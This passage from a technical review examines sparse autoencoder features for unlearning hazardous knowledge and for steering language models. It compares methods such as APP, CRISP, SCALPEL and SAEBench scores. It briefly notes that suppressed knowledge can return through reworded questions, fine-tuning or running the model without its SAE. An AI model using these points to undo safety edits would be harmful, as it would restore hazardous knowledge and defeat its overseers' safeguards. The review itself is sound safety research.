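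Much of the improvement therefore comes from using features as detectors, which requires a clean encoder but not a selective decoder direction. The unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so they barely tested whether the model could still answer harmless biology questions. A harmless question that exceeded the threshold would get the same strong edit as a hazardous one.

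In a more demanding test on closely related texts, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the Harry Potter books and then tried to suppress their contents while keeping those of a fan encyclopedia. The score for knowledge of the books fell by 95%, and the score for the encyclopedia rose by 5%. The method did much less to reduce the model's tendency to reproduce the books word for word, which fell by only 45%.

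Muhamed and colleagues also selected features without using any text to be forgotten, by searching the descriptions on Neuronpedia for biology or cybersecurity. Twenty features chosen this way outperformed both RMU and the original clamping method. This is direct evidence that readable descriptions can help identify useful features, although they tried several thresholds and highlighted the best one for each subject.

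### Graded suppression

Clamping treats every activation of a feature alike. If a feature fires at different strengths for different concepts, an edit could suppress it only at the strengths typical of the unwanted concept. Fereidouni and colleagues tested such edits and examined whether units with higher separability scores allow more selective removal.

Their own method is Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). For each activation $x$ of a unit, it estimates the probability that $x$ came from the unwanted concept $c$, assuming that all $k$ concepts are equally common, and reduces the activation in proportion:

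$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{q_c(x)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} q_m(x)}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \big(1 - \pi_c(x)\big)\,x .$$

Here $q_m$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on texts about concept $m$. The method applies the formula only within 2.5 standard deviations of the average for $c$, because estimates further out are based on few examples.

Suppose a feature's activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 6 on sports news and 3 on business news. To remove sport, APP changes the activations as follows:

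| Activation | Density for sport | Density for business | Probability of sport | After APP | After full masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Outside the window | Outside the window | Not used | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.242 | 0.18 | 3.27 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.242 | 0.054 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 9 | Outside the window | Outside the window | Not used | 9 | 0 |

APP nearly eliminates a typical sports activation and leaves a typical business activation unchanged, while full masking removes both. In the last row, an activation of 9 almost certainly indicates sport, but APP leaves it unchanged because it falls outside the window.

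Fereidouni and colleagues tested labels for parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. Separability was higher for SAE features than for neurons on all five sets of labels. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, an SAE with about 65,000 features raised it from 0.31 to 0.62 for named entities and from 0.41 to 0.68 for encyclopedia categories. The researchers also had the model predict the label of each text or word, suppressed one label's concept at a time, and measured how far accuracy fell on that label and on the others. The table gives these drops in percentage points for neurons and for the same SAE.

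| Labels and method | Neurons: target | Neurons: others | SAE: target | SAE: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, APP | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| News topics, full masking | 28.4 | 18.7 | 67.4 | 7.1 |
| Named entities, APP | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |
| Named entities, full masking | 25.9 | 12.5 | 55.3 | 17.1 |
| Parts of speech, APP | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| Parts of speech, full masking | 71.0 | 59.4 | 67.6 | 67.6 |

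Precision here is the target concept's drop in accuracy, or in the model's confidence, minus the average drop for the other concepts. Four Gemma SAEs, five sets of labels and these two measures give 40 comparisons between SAE features and neurons. APP was more precise on SAE features in 38 of them. AURA, an earlier method that dampens each unit by a fixed factor depending on how well it detects the concept, was more precise on SAE features in all 40. Full masking was more precise on SAE features in only 19.

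The 40 comparisons are not independent, because they compare four related SAEs with the same neurons. The precision measure also combines the strength of an effect with its selectivity. For parts of speech, precision under APP was 30 points for the SAE and 22 for the neurons. But the SAE's side effects were nearly half as large as its intended effect, compared with less than a fifth for the neurons. By this ratio, APP was more selective on this SAE than on neurons for three of the five sets of labels.

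Full masking probably did poorly on SAEs because the researchers masked too large a share of the features. The method zeroes the 20 or 30% of units most active for the concept. Since fewer than 100 of the SAE's 65,000 features are active at once, that share may include almost every feature that matters for any label. The part-of-speech result fits this explanation, since the target and the other labels lost exactly the same accuracy.

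In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, APP was again more precise on SAE features than on neurons in nine of ten comparisons. But it damaged general prediction much more on SAE features, raising perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1, compared with at most 0.27 on neurons. In Gemma, the two increases were much closer. Concept removal can therefore look precise when only the labels are measured, even if the model's other predictions get worse.

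### Separability and selective removal

Across these results, units with higher separability allowed more precise removal. Separability correlated with the drop in accuracy on the target concept relative to other concepts, at 0.771 for graded methods (averaged over APP, AURA and two other methods) and 0.657 for full masking. This is the main evidence that cleaner features give better interventions.

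However, the correlation pools neurons with SAE features. Neurons generally score low on both measures and SAE features high, so pooling them would produce a strong correlation even if separability made no difference among SAEs. The published scores, which contain 35 pairs of values from two base models and five SAEs on five sets of labels, reproduce the figure of 0.771. With only the 25 SAE pairs, the correlation falls to 0.56. Some of this remaining correlation reflects differences between the sets of labels, since in Gemma emotions were both poorly separated and hard to remove selectively. After subtracting each label set's average, the correlation across the four Gemma SAEs is 0.29, which is compatible with no link given only 20 pairs.

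The location of the edits also makes the test more likely to find a positive link. Fereidouni and colleagues intervened after the last layer, at the token where the model predicts the label, so no later layers could leave the change unused, compensate for it or transform it. The link might be weaker for edits in the middle of a model. Their separability scores may also overstate the role of rarely active features. These features can automatically score 1, but the removal methods skip any that fire on fewer than 10% of a concept's texts.

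A more controlled test is to change how the SAE learns and keep the rest of the procedure fixed. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) did this in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, using small language models trained on facts about invented authors. The task was to suppress the facts about some authors and keep the facts about the others. An ordinary SAE gains little from learning a feature for one author, because a single author accounts for very little of the variation in the activations. Their method, SCALPEL, adds a training term that makes texts about the same author activate similar features, and makes those features differ from the ones other texts activate. They score each feature by its average activation on the author's texts divided by its average on background texts.

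The five best features per author had an average score of 1.9 in the ordinary SAE and 24.5 with SCALPEL. Removing the features selected with SCALPEL also preserved more of the model's other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting, and SCALPEL was competitive with RMU. Zehavi and colleagues then removed 50 features one at a time. Features with higher scores generally gave a better balance between forgetting and retention, but the ranking was imperfect. They attribute this partly to the score ignoring the decoder direction. The result supports a positive link between disentanglement and causal effectiveness across individual SAE features, at least when researchers train the dictionary to separate the targets they want to remove.

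Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, used the same benchmark of invented authors but varied the number of features. They multiplied each selected feature by a weight between 1 and 0.02, depending on how much more active it was on the author to forget. Their selectivity score is the rise in the model's loss on that author divided by the rise on the others. In GPT-2 Large, selectivity rose from 1.08 with 4,000 features to 5.52 with 64,000, while the overlap between features active on the two groups of authors fell from 0.90 to 0.47 among the 2,048 most relevant features. In GPT-2 Small, the overlap rose to almost 1, and selectivity fell from 2.34 to 2.03.

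Both patterns fit a positive link, though Llama-3.2-1B was less consistent. As its dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 features, overlap rose from 0.91 to 0.95, but so did selectivity, from 3.08 to 4.35. Reconstruction error could explain part of the gains in the larger models. Hatua and colleagues replaced the activations with the edited SAE's output, so any reconstruction error raised the loss on both groups and pulled the ratio towards 1. Larger dictionaries usually have less reconstruction error, which would raise the ratio even if their features were no cleaner.

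### Suppressed or deleted

Clamping and graded suppression leave the model's weights unchanged. Anyone who can run the model without the SAE gets the original knowledge back, so these methods can work only if users reach the model through a controlled service. Even then, the suppression can be incomplete. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the questions restored part of the accuracy lost to SAE steering.

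Muhamed and colleagues tested how easily further training brings the knowledge back by fine-tuning models on the biology test questions for ten rounds. The RMU model relearned quickly and eventually did better than the original model after the same training. When the guardrails were added after training, accuracy rose only gradually. When they were active during training, accuracy stayed near chance for about six rounds, then recovered. Activation-based suppression can therefore resist relearning for a while, but the weights may still contain the knowledge that the guardrails filter.

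Several newer methods use SAE features to change the model's weights, so the SAE isn't needed when the model runs. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad et al., 2025) fine-tunes the model to stop activating selected features on the text to forget, and to keep its original activations on related harmless text. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9% with CRISP and to 34.5% with RMU. Accuracy on ordinary biology questions, which test selectivity more strictly than history or geography questions, fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU. The gaps between the two methods were smaller on cybersecurity.

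Some of the features CRISP suppressed had no single clear meaning. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature labeled as relating to flowers also fired on text about viruses, and one labeled as relating to financial crises also fired on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing these features may have helped remove hazardous knowledge, but it could also affect how the model handles flowers and financial crises. CRISP's training objective also measures only the features that the SAE detects, so the model could satisfy it by representing the same knowledge in a way the SAE misses. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain.

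Wang and colleagues used larger sets of features. They retrained the model to move its activations on the text to be forgotten into the space spanned by the decoder directions of the features least related to the subject, and penalised weight changes outside the space spanned by those of the most related features. With 1,024 features, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell from 37.6% to 23.9%, slightly below chance, while its general knowledge accuracy fell by only about one point. Steering with a single cybersecurity feature at a strength of −200 reduced cybersecurity accuracy to 29.9%, but accuracy on a mathematics test dropped to zero. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of features, because the first method retrains the model while steering changes its activations by a large amount. After retraining, accuracy on reworded questions stayed at or below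 25%, so retraining was more robust to rewording than steering was.

A related method has also worked outside language tasks. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) retrained robot control models that sometimes continued a task as if they had picked up an object when they had not. Training reduced the activations of features associated with this error and increased those of features associated with success. The error rate fell by 21.7 percentage points on average and task success rose by 22.1, but about 11% of the behaviours that had succeeded before retraining now failed.

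Low accuracy can also result from damage to the model. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, checked for this in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model that writes by filling in masked words over several rounds. They trained the model to suppress the space spanned by 64 decoder directions in each of three layers, and compared selected directions with random ones.

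| Directions suppressed | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 64.6% |
| Random directions | 32.4% | 62.2% |
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| SAE features selected for the subject | 26.8% | 60.3% |

Suppressing random directions had about two-thirds of the effect of suppressing the selected features. When asked for written answers, the model returned nothing for about 90% of cybersecurity prompts in both cases. Most of the lost accuracy therefore may not reflect the removal of specific knowledge. Suppressing the selected features had a larger effect on the target, but it also reduced general knowledge more.

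In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish suppression from deletion by restoring features after unlearning. They applied twelve unlearning methods to image classifiers, and most of the methods reduced accuracy on one class, such as birds, to near zero. For each class, they selected the SAE features whose activity best identified it. In the original model, ablating 20 bird features lowered accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on the other nine classes by less than 0.3 points. Features chosen only for how well they detect a class therefore had strong and highly selective effects here, although ten distinct image classes are much easier to separate than subjects in a language model.

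They then ran each image through the original and the unlearned model, and changed the selected features in the unlearned model to

$$f_j^{\text{new}} = f_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\,\big(f_j^{\text{original}} - f_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big), \qquad \alpha = 10 .$$

This edit restored much of the lost accuracy for most methods in at least one layer. For birds, accuracy after unlearning with SCRUB rose from 6% to 100%. Even a model retrained without bird images, starting from a general pretrained model, went from 0% to between 96% and 100%. Only EU-K, which resets some of the model's layers, stayed at 0% throughout. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress information, and that retraining leaves intact what the model learned in pretraining.

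The test is less direct than this conclusion suggests, because the restored values come from the original model. If a feature fires at 4 in the original and 0 in the unlearned model, the edit sets it to 40, ten times its original value. Recovery therefore shows that later layers still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned model still computes that signal from the image. A more informative test of deletion would use only information in the unlearned model's own activations. Jang and colleagues leave the extension to language models for future work.

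## How sparsity, dictionary size and training objective affect both properties

Most experiments so far compared the features of finished SAEs. A more direct test of the trade-off is to vary the training and see whether one property improves while the other gets worse. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained over 200 SAEs for such comparisons. These SAEs covered seven designs, three dictionary sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and L0 values from 20 to about 1,000, and all were trained on the same text in the same order.

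### Two scores based on ablation

Besides RAVEL, absorption and automated interpretability, SAEBench includes two scores that depend on ablating features.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. Its training texts are biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it learns gender along with profession. The experimenter then ablates the features that contribute most to a separate gender probe, usually 20 of them, and tests the biased probe on biographies with all four combinations. If $A$ is the accuracy at identifying the profession,

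$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after ablation}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}} .$$

Suppose the biased probe gets 65% right and a probe trained only on profession gets 95%. If ablation raises the biased probe's accuracy to 77%, the score is (77 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. The experimenter trains one probe per class, such as dentist or architect, and ablates the features most relevant to each class in turn. With $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after ablating the features for class $i$,

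$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big) .$$

If ablating each class's features lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 15 percentage points and that of the other probes by 3, the score is 0.12. Karvonen and colleagues print the subtractions in the reverse order, which would make good scores negative. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score by drops in accuracy, as in this example.

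SCR and TPP are high only if a small group of features contains most of the information about one concept and little about the others. Unlike activation scores, they depend on the decoder directions. But the probes take the edited activation as input, and the language model never runs on it, so a feature that later layers don't use could still score well. Both scores measure whether an ablation removes information from the activation, which is necessary for a change in behaviour but does not guarantee one.

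### Scores that rise together and scores that conflict

The table shows how three changes affected the scores on Gemma-2-2B. "Improves" means a better result, which for absorption means less absorption.

| Change | Automated interpretability | Absorption | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features | Improves | Worsens | Mostly worsens | Worsens | No trend reported |
| Higher L0 | Often worsens | Improves | Best at moderate L0 | Improves | Improves |
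| Matryoshka design, L0 of 40 to 200 | Not the best | Best | Best | Best | Best |

Larger dictionaries improve interpretability and reconstruction but worsen absorption, SCR and TPP scores. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million features. Karvonen and colleagues favour feature splitting as the explanation, since a narrower feature is easier to describe but carries less of the broader concept. Larger dictionaries therefore seem to make individual features clearer but spread each concept's effect across more features. This doesn't mean that each feature has a weaker effect where it fires.

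Ablating 20 features removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary, so Karvonen and colleagues also tried ablating between 5 and 500. They report that most designs still got worse as the dictionary grew. They describe Matryoshka SAEs as the only exception, but according to an appendix caption, ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR. They trained SAEs of every size on the same 500 million tokens, so part of the decline could come from larger SAEs needing more training.

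Lower L0 improves feature descriptions but hurts scores on TPP and RAVEL, which were best at L0 values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a tight limit on active features forces several concepts into one feature. SCR did not do best at high L0, although it also relies on ablation and probes. In the steering comparison of 90 SAEs, interpretability predicted steering success most strongly at low L0, so the effect of sparsity also depends on the intervention.

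The Matryoshka SAE results are the best evidence in SAEBench against a general trade-off between disentanglement and causal effectiveness. Matryoshka SAEs led on measures of both, with margins of 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption, though their reconstruction was slightly worse. The advantage mostly disappeared above an L0 of 200, and on SCR it did not appear at all in the smaller Pythia-160M.

Unlearning scores followed none of these patterns. ReLU SAEs, the weakest design on most metrics, did about as well as the others, and scores depended heavily on the layer. In Gemma Scope, SAEs from the latest layer tested in each model scored near zero at every size.

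### Whether the scores measure what they should

Chanin's audit found RAVEL's combined score very stable but SCR and TPP much less reliable. When he ablated 50 features, TPP averaged 0.094 over five runs on the same SAE, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, which is almost as large as the average score. The corresponding threshold was 0.031 for SCR with ten features and only 0.016 for automated interpretability. When he ablated 500 features, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, although more training would be expected to improve an SAE.

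Chanin also tested the scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and compared their scores with how closely their decoder directions matched the true ones. The rank correlation for SCR was 0.65 with ten ablated features but −0.64 with 500. The correlation probably turned negative because a perfect dictionary needs only one ablation to remove a concept, and the other 499 can only do damage. Even with ten ablations, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. For TPP with ten ablated features, the rank correlation was −0.03. Chanin recommends against using either score.

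The 30 to 40% margins on SCR are probably too large to be noise, but it is unclear what they measure. SAEBench's main results come from ablating 20 features, a number between one setting where better SAEs scored higher on the artificial data and another where they scored lower. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is therefore stronger on RAVEL, which is stable and involves the model's own answers, and on absorption, which Chanin did not audit.

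### Similar scores from different features

Quite different dictionaries could also produce good scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They trained four SAE designs on three language models and ran the SAEBench tests on each one. The table shows the results for a ReLU SAE with 16,384 features on Gemma-2-2B.

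| Training tokens | Automated interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.696 | 0.253 | 0.025 | 0.632 | 0.006 |
| 25 million | 0.713 | 0.275 | 0.028 | 0.622 | 0.024 |
| 50 million | 0.731 | 0.262 | 0.029 | 0.628 | 0.011 |
| 500 million | 0.734 | 0.261 | 0.030 | 0.637 | 0.008 |

A hundredfold increase in data changed most scores little, but the unlearning score quadrupled and then fell by two-thirds. To compute this score, SAEBench tries 16 settings of the clamping procedure, keeps those that preserve at least 99% of accuracy on unrelated questions, and takes the lowest accuracy that any of them produces on hazardous biology questions. If the score is one minus that accuracy, a score of 0.006 means that the best setting suppressed correct answers to only about six questions in a thousand. When scores are this low, a few questions can change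 the ranking of SAEs.

The scores are probably low because these SAEs are very dense. With an L0 of 914 to 997, the average feature fires on about 6% of tokens, well above the clamping procedure's limit of 1% on ordinary text, so there may be few useful features left to clamp. This makes the unlearning score depend on L0 for a reason largely unrelated to how clean or effective the features are.

Ghosh and colleagues then matched each feature from the smaller runs with one from the 500-million-token SAE. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same reference feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

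| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same match for encoder and decoder | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same match | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

In one loosely matched pair, the feature from the small run responded to medical topics and its counterpart to mathematical expressions and code. Two SAEs can have nearly the same overall scores but largely different features, so the scores are poor evidence of what any particular feature does. Chanin cites earlier work in which SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features, so more data is not the only thing that changes features. A second run with 500 million tokens would show how many shared features to expect from full training.

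The choice of training data involved something closer to a trade-off. Ghosh and colleagues compared sampling activations at random with selecting activations that were far apart from each other. Selecting for variety gave higher automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons, but random sampling tended to do better on SCR, TPP and RAVEL. L0 may explain part of the difference in the ReLU SAEs, because selecting for variety lowered it, and a lower L0 tends to help descriptions and hurt RAVEL. But the pattern also appeared in BatchTopK SAEs, where the designer sets L0. Selecting for variety also favours long activation vectors, 19 to 29% longer than average in Gemma, so the resulting features may be easy to describe but less useful on ordinary text.

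### Limits on recovering the true concepts

These results depend on particular designs and datasets. Two theoretical papers ask whether SAEs could in principle learn one clean feature per concept.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* assumes that the model stores concepts with strengths $\mathbf{s}$ along fixed directions, the columns of a matrix $W$, so that $\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{s}$. It analyses an SAE whose decoder directions are exactly these columns, with activations

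$$\mathbf{f} = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}W\,\mathbf{s}) .$$

Three concepts in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −1/2. If only the first concept is present, at strength 0.7, the other two activations are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so recovery is perfect. If all three are present, at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the first feature fires at $0.7 - 0.25 - 0.15 = 0.3$ instead of 0.7, and the others do not fire. The paper proves that recovery becomes exact as the chance of two concepts occurring together approaches zero, but not in general.

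Neither case involves a trade-off between clean features and strong effects. Poor recovery weakens ablation, but steering still works because the decoder directions are correct.

The proof covers only mild superposition, because it requires that no two concept directions overlap positively, and a space can contain at most twice as many such directions as it has dimensions. The solution is also not always the best one for the paper's loss, which has no sparsity penalty. In the example, an SAE with four features could reconstruct every vector perfectly by representing the positive and negative parts of each neuron separately, without finding any of the concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also found that one design, Matching Pursuit, improved reconstruction of artificial data without learning the true concepts.

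As a partial remedy, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* gives more weight in the loss to dimensions that seem to carry a single meaning. This raised automated interpretability scores by an average of 3.8 points across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. These scores measure how well descriptions of features predict their activations, so the features' causal effects could have become stronger, become weaker or stayed the same.

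### The price of single-meaning features

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, argue that clean features have a price in L0 (the rate) or reconstruction error (the distortion). They measure polysemanticity by comparing each of the $m$ feature directions with the true concept directions:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\cos^2(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{v}_\ell)\Big) .$$

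A feature that matches one concept exactly contributes 0 to the sum, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts contributes 1/2. Requiring a low $P$ restricts the choice of SAEs, so it can never improve the best available combination of L0 and error. Mencattini and colleagues show that how much it worsens that combination, if at all, depends on how often concepts occur together.

Suppose two concepts, A and B, occur together on 20% of tokens and each occurs alone on 5%. In the simplified model, a feature adds each of its concepts in full or not at all, and the error is the number of concepts wrongly added or left out.

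| Dictionary | L0 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean features, at most one active | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clean features, no limit | 0.5 | 0 |
| One merged feature for A and B | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For clean features, L0 and error always add up to 0.5, the average number of concepts per token, so a clean dictionary needs an L0 of at least 0.4 to match the merged feature's error of 0.1. An SAE limited to one active feature therefore reconstructs better if it merges the two concepts.

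The theory contains no language model, so it has no direct implications for behaviour, but the example shows what ablation would do if later layers used A and B separately. With at most one active feature, the clean feature for A fires on every token with A alone and, if tokens with both are split evenly between the two clean features, on half of those. Ablating it removes A from 60% of the tokens that contain it. The merged feature fires on every token that contains A, but ablating it also subtracts B. If L0 can rise, ablating the clean feature for A removes A from every token and leaves B intact. Clean features therefore have less causal effect only if L0 stays fixed, because they then miss some of the tokens they should fire on. In steering, the clean direction is more selective in every case.

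Matryoshka SAEs fit this account, since their better feature separation came with worse reconstruction. They still did well on interventions, which shows that worse reconstruction need not reduce causal effects.

Mencattini and colleagues also used the theory to judge nine SAEBench scores. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one was at least as sparse and as accurate as the other, and expected that one to have less clean features. On TopK SAEs, the automated interpretability score contradicted this prediction in 89% of pairs, and the unlearning score in 76%. They conclude that these scores do not track polysemanticity. But the theorem concerns the cleanest SAE that meets given sparsity and accuracy requirements. An SAE that meets strict requirements also meets looser ones, so it can have cleaner features than an SAE that meets only the looser ones. The results do show that the sparser, more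 accurate SAEs often had features that were easier to describe.

### Training for effects on the model

The standard loss does not measure the model's behaviour, so a natural remedy is to add something that does. End-to-end training compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE in place. A common version adds the ordinary reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \mathbf{x}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{\mathbf{x}})\big) + \beta\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 .$$

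Here $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the SAE leaves it unchanged. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that briefly fine-tuning already trained ReLU SAEs on a loss of this kind, using 15 million tokens, substantially improved their results on sparse probing and RAVEL. Both properties therefore improved, but results for other SAE designs and other scores were mixed. The Apollo SAEs in the earlier test on countries and continents also trained on the model's outputs, and they separated the two attributes less well than neurons did. This is understandable because the loss rewards the reconstruction as a whole, and a group of entangled features can preserve the model's predictions as well as a group of clean ones.

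A more direct approach is to use a training objective that favors individual features with causal effects. Menon, Shrivastava, Krueger and Lubana (2024) proposed one in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* after finding that features that tracked a property of the input did not always affect the model's computation. They studied small models trained on artificial languages, such as nested brackets, and describe their tests of the objective as preliminary.

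*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* selects features by their estimated effect on the next-token loss. After training a Matryoshka SAE, the method scores the features in the smallest nested dictionary by gradient attribution. It keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, freezes its encoder directions, resets everything else and trains again. Seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B produced a core of 197 features. To check that the core was useful, the researchers also trained an SAE with 197 random encoder directions, and it soon stopped using them.

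New SAEs built around the core had less absorption and better RAVEL scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but automated interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0. This drop is weak evidence that the influential core features are hard to describe, because SAEBench computes interpretability from 1,000 randomly chosen active features and the core makes up only 0.3% of a dictionary of 65,000. Unless most other features never fire, about three of the 1,000 would come from the core, so the drop must come mainly from the remaining features. The core features did not count towards the sparsity limit, though a version that counted them showed similar trends.

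*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) changes the encoder instead of the loss. Ordinary features fire only for positive values, so "man" and "woman" need separate features even if the model represents them as opposite ends of one line. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, along with their signs, so one feature can fire positively for "man" and negatively for "woman". For pairs like this, the design should increase completeness, and ablating the feature removes whichever concept is present.

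Zhu and colleagues steered two models towards safer behaviour and measured their safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and their general knowledge on MMLU. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, layer 18: HarmBench | Qwen3-4B: MMLU | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12: HarmBench | Gemma-2-2B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 48.8 |
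| TopK SAE | 78.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 81.3 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 51.3 |
| Difference between averages | 80.6 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 51.0 |

AbsTopK beat the other two SAEs on both measures, here and at one other layer of each model. Strength and selectivity improved together, though some of the margins were below one point. The difference between averages, which needs labelled examples, scored higher on HarmBench in three of the four comparisons but did not score higher on MMLU in any of them.

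The effect on disentanglement is less clear. Zhu and colleagues also report better results on probing tasks, but signed features suit only concepts with opposite meanings. In the toy model with known directions, the network stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions because they rarely occurred together, whether or not their meanings were related. An AbsTopK feature on such a line would respond to two unrelated concepts, so its activity would no longer have one meaning. Steering with it could still be selective, because the sign determines which concept it promotes.
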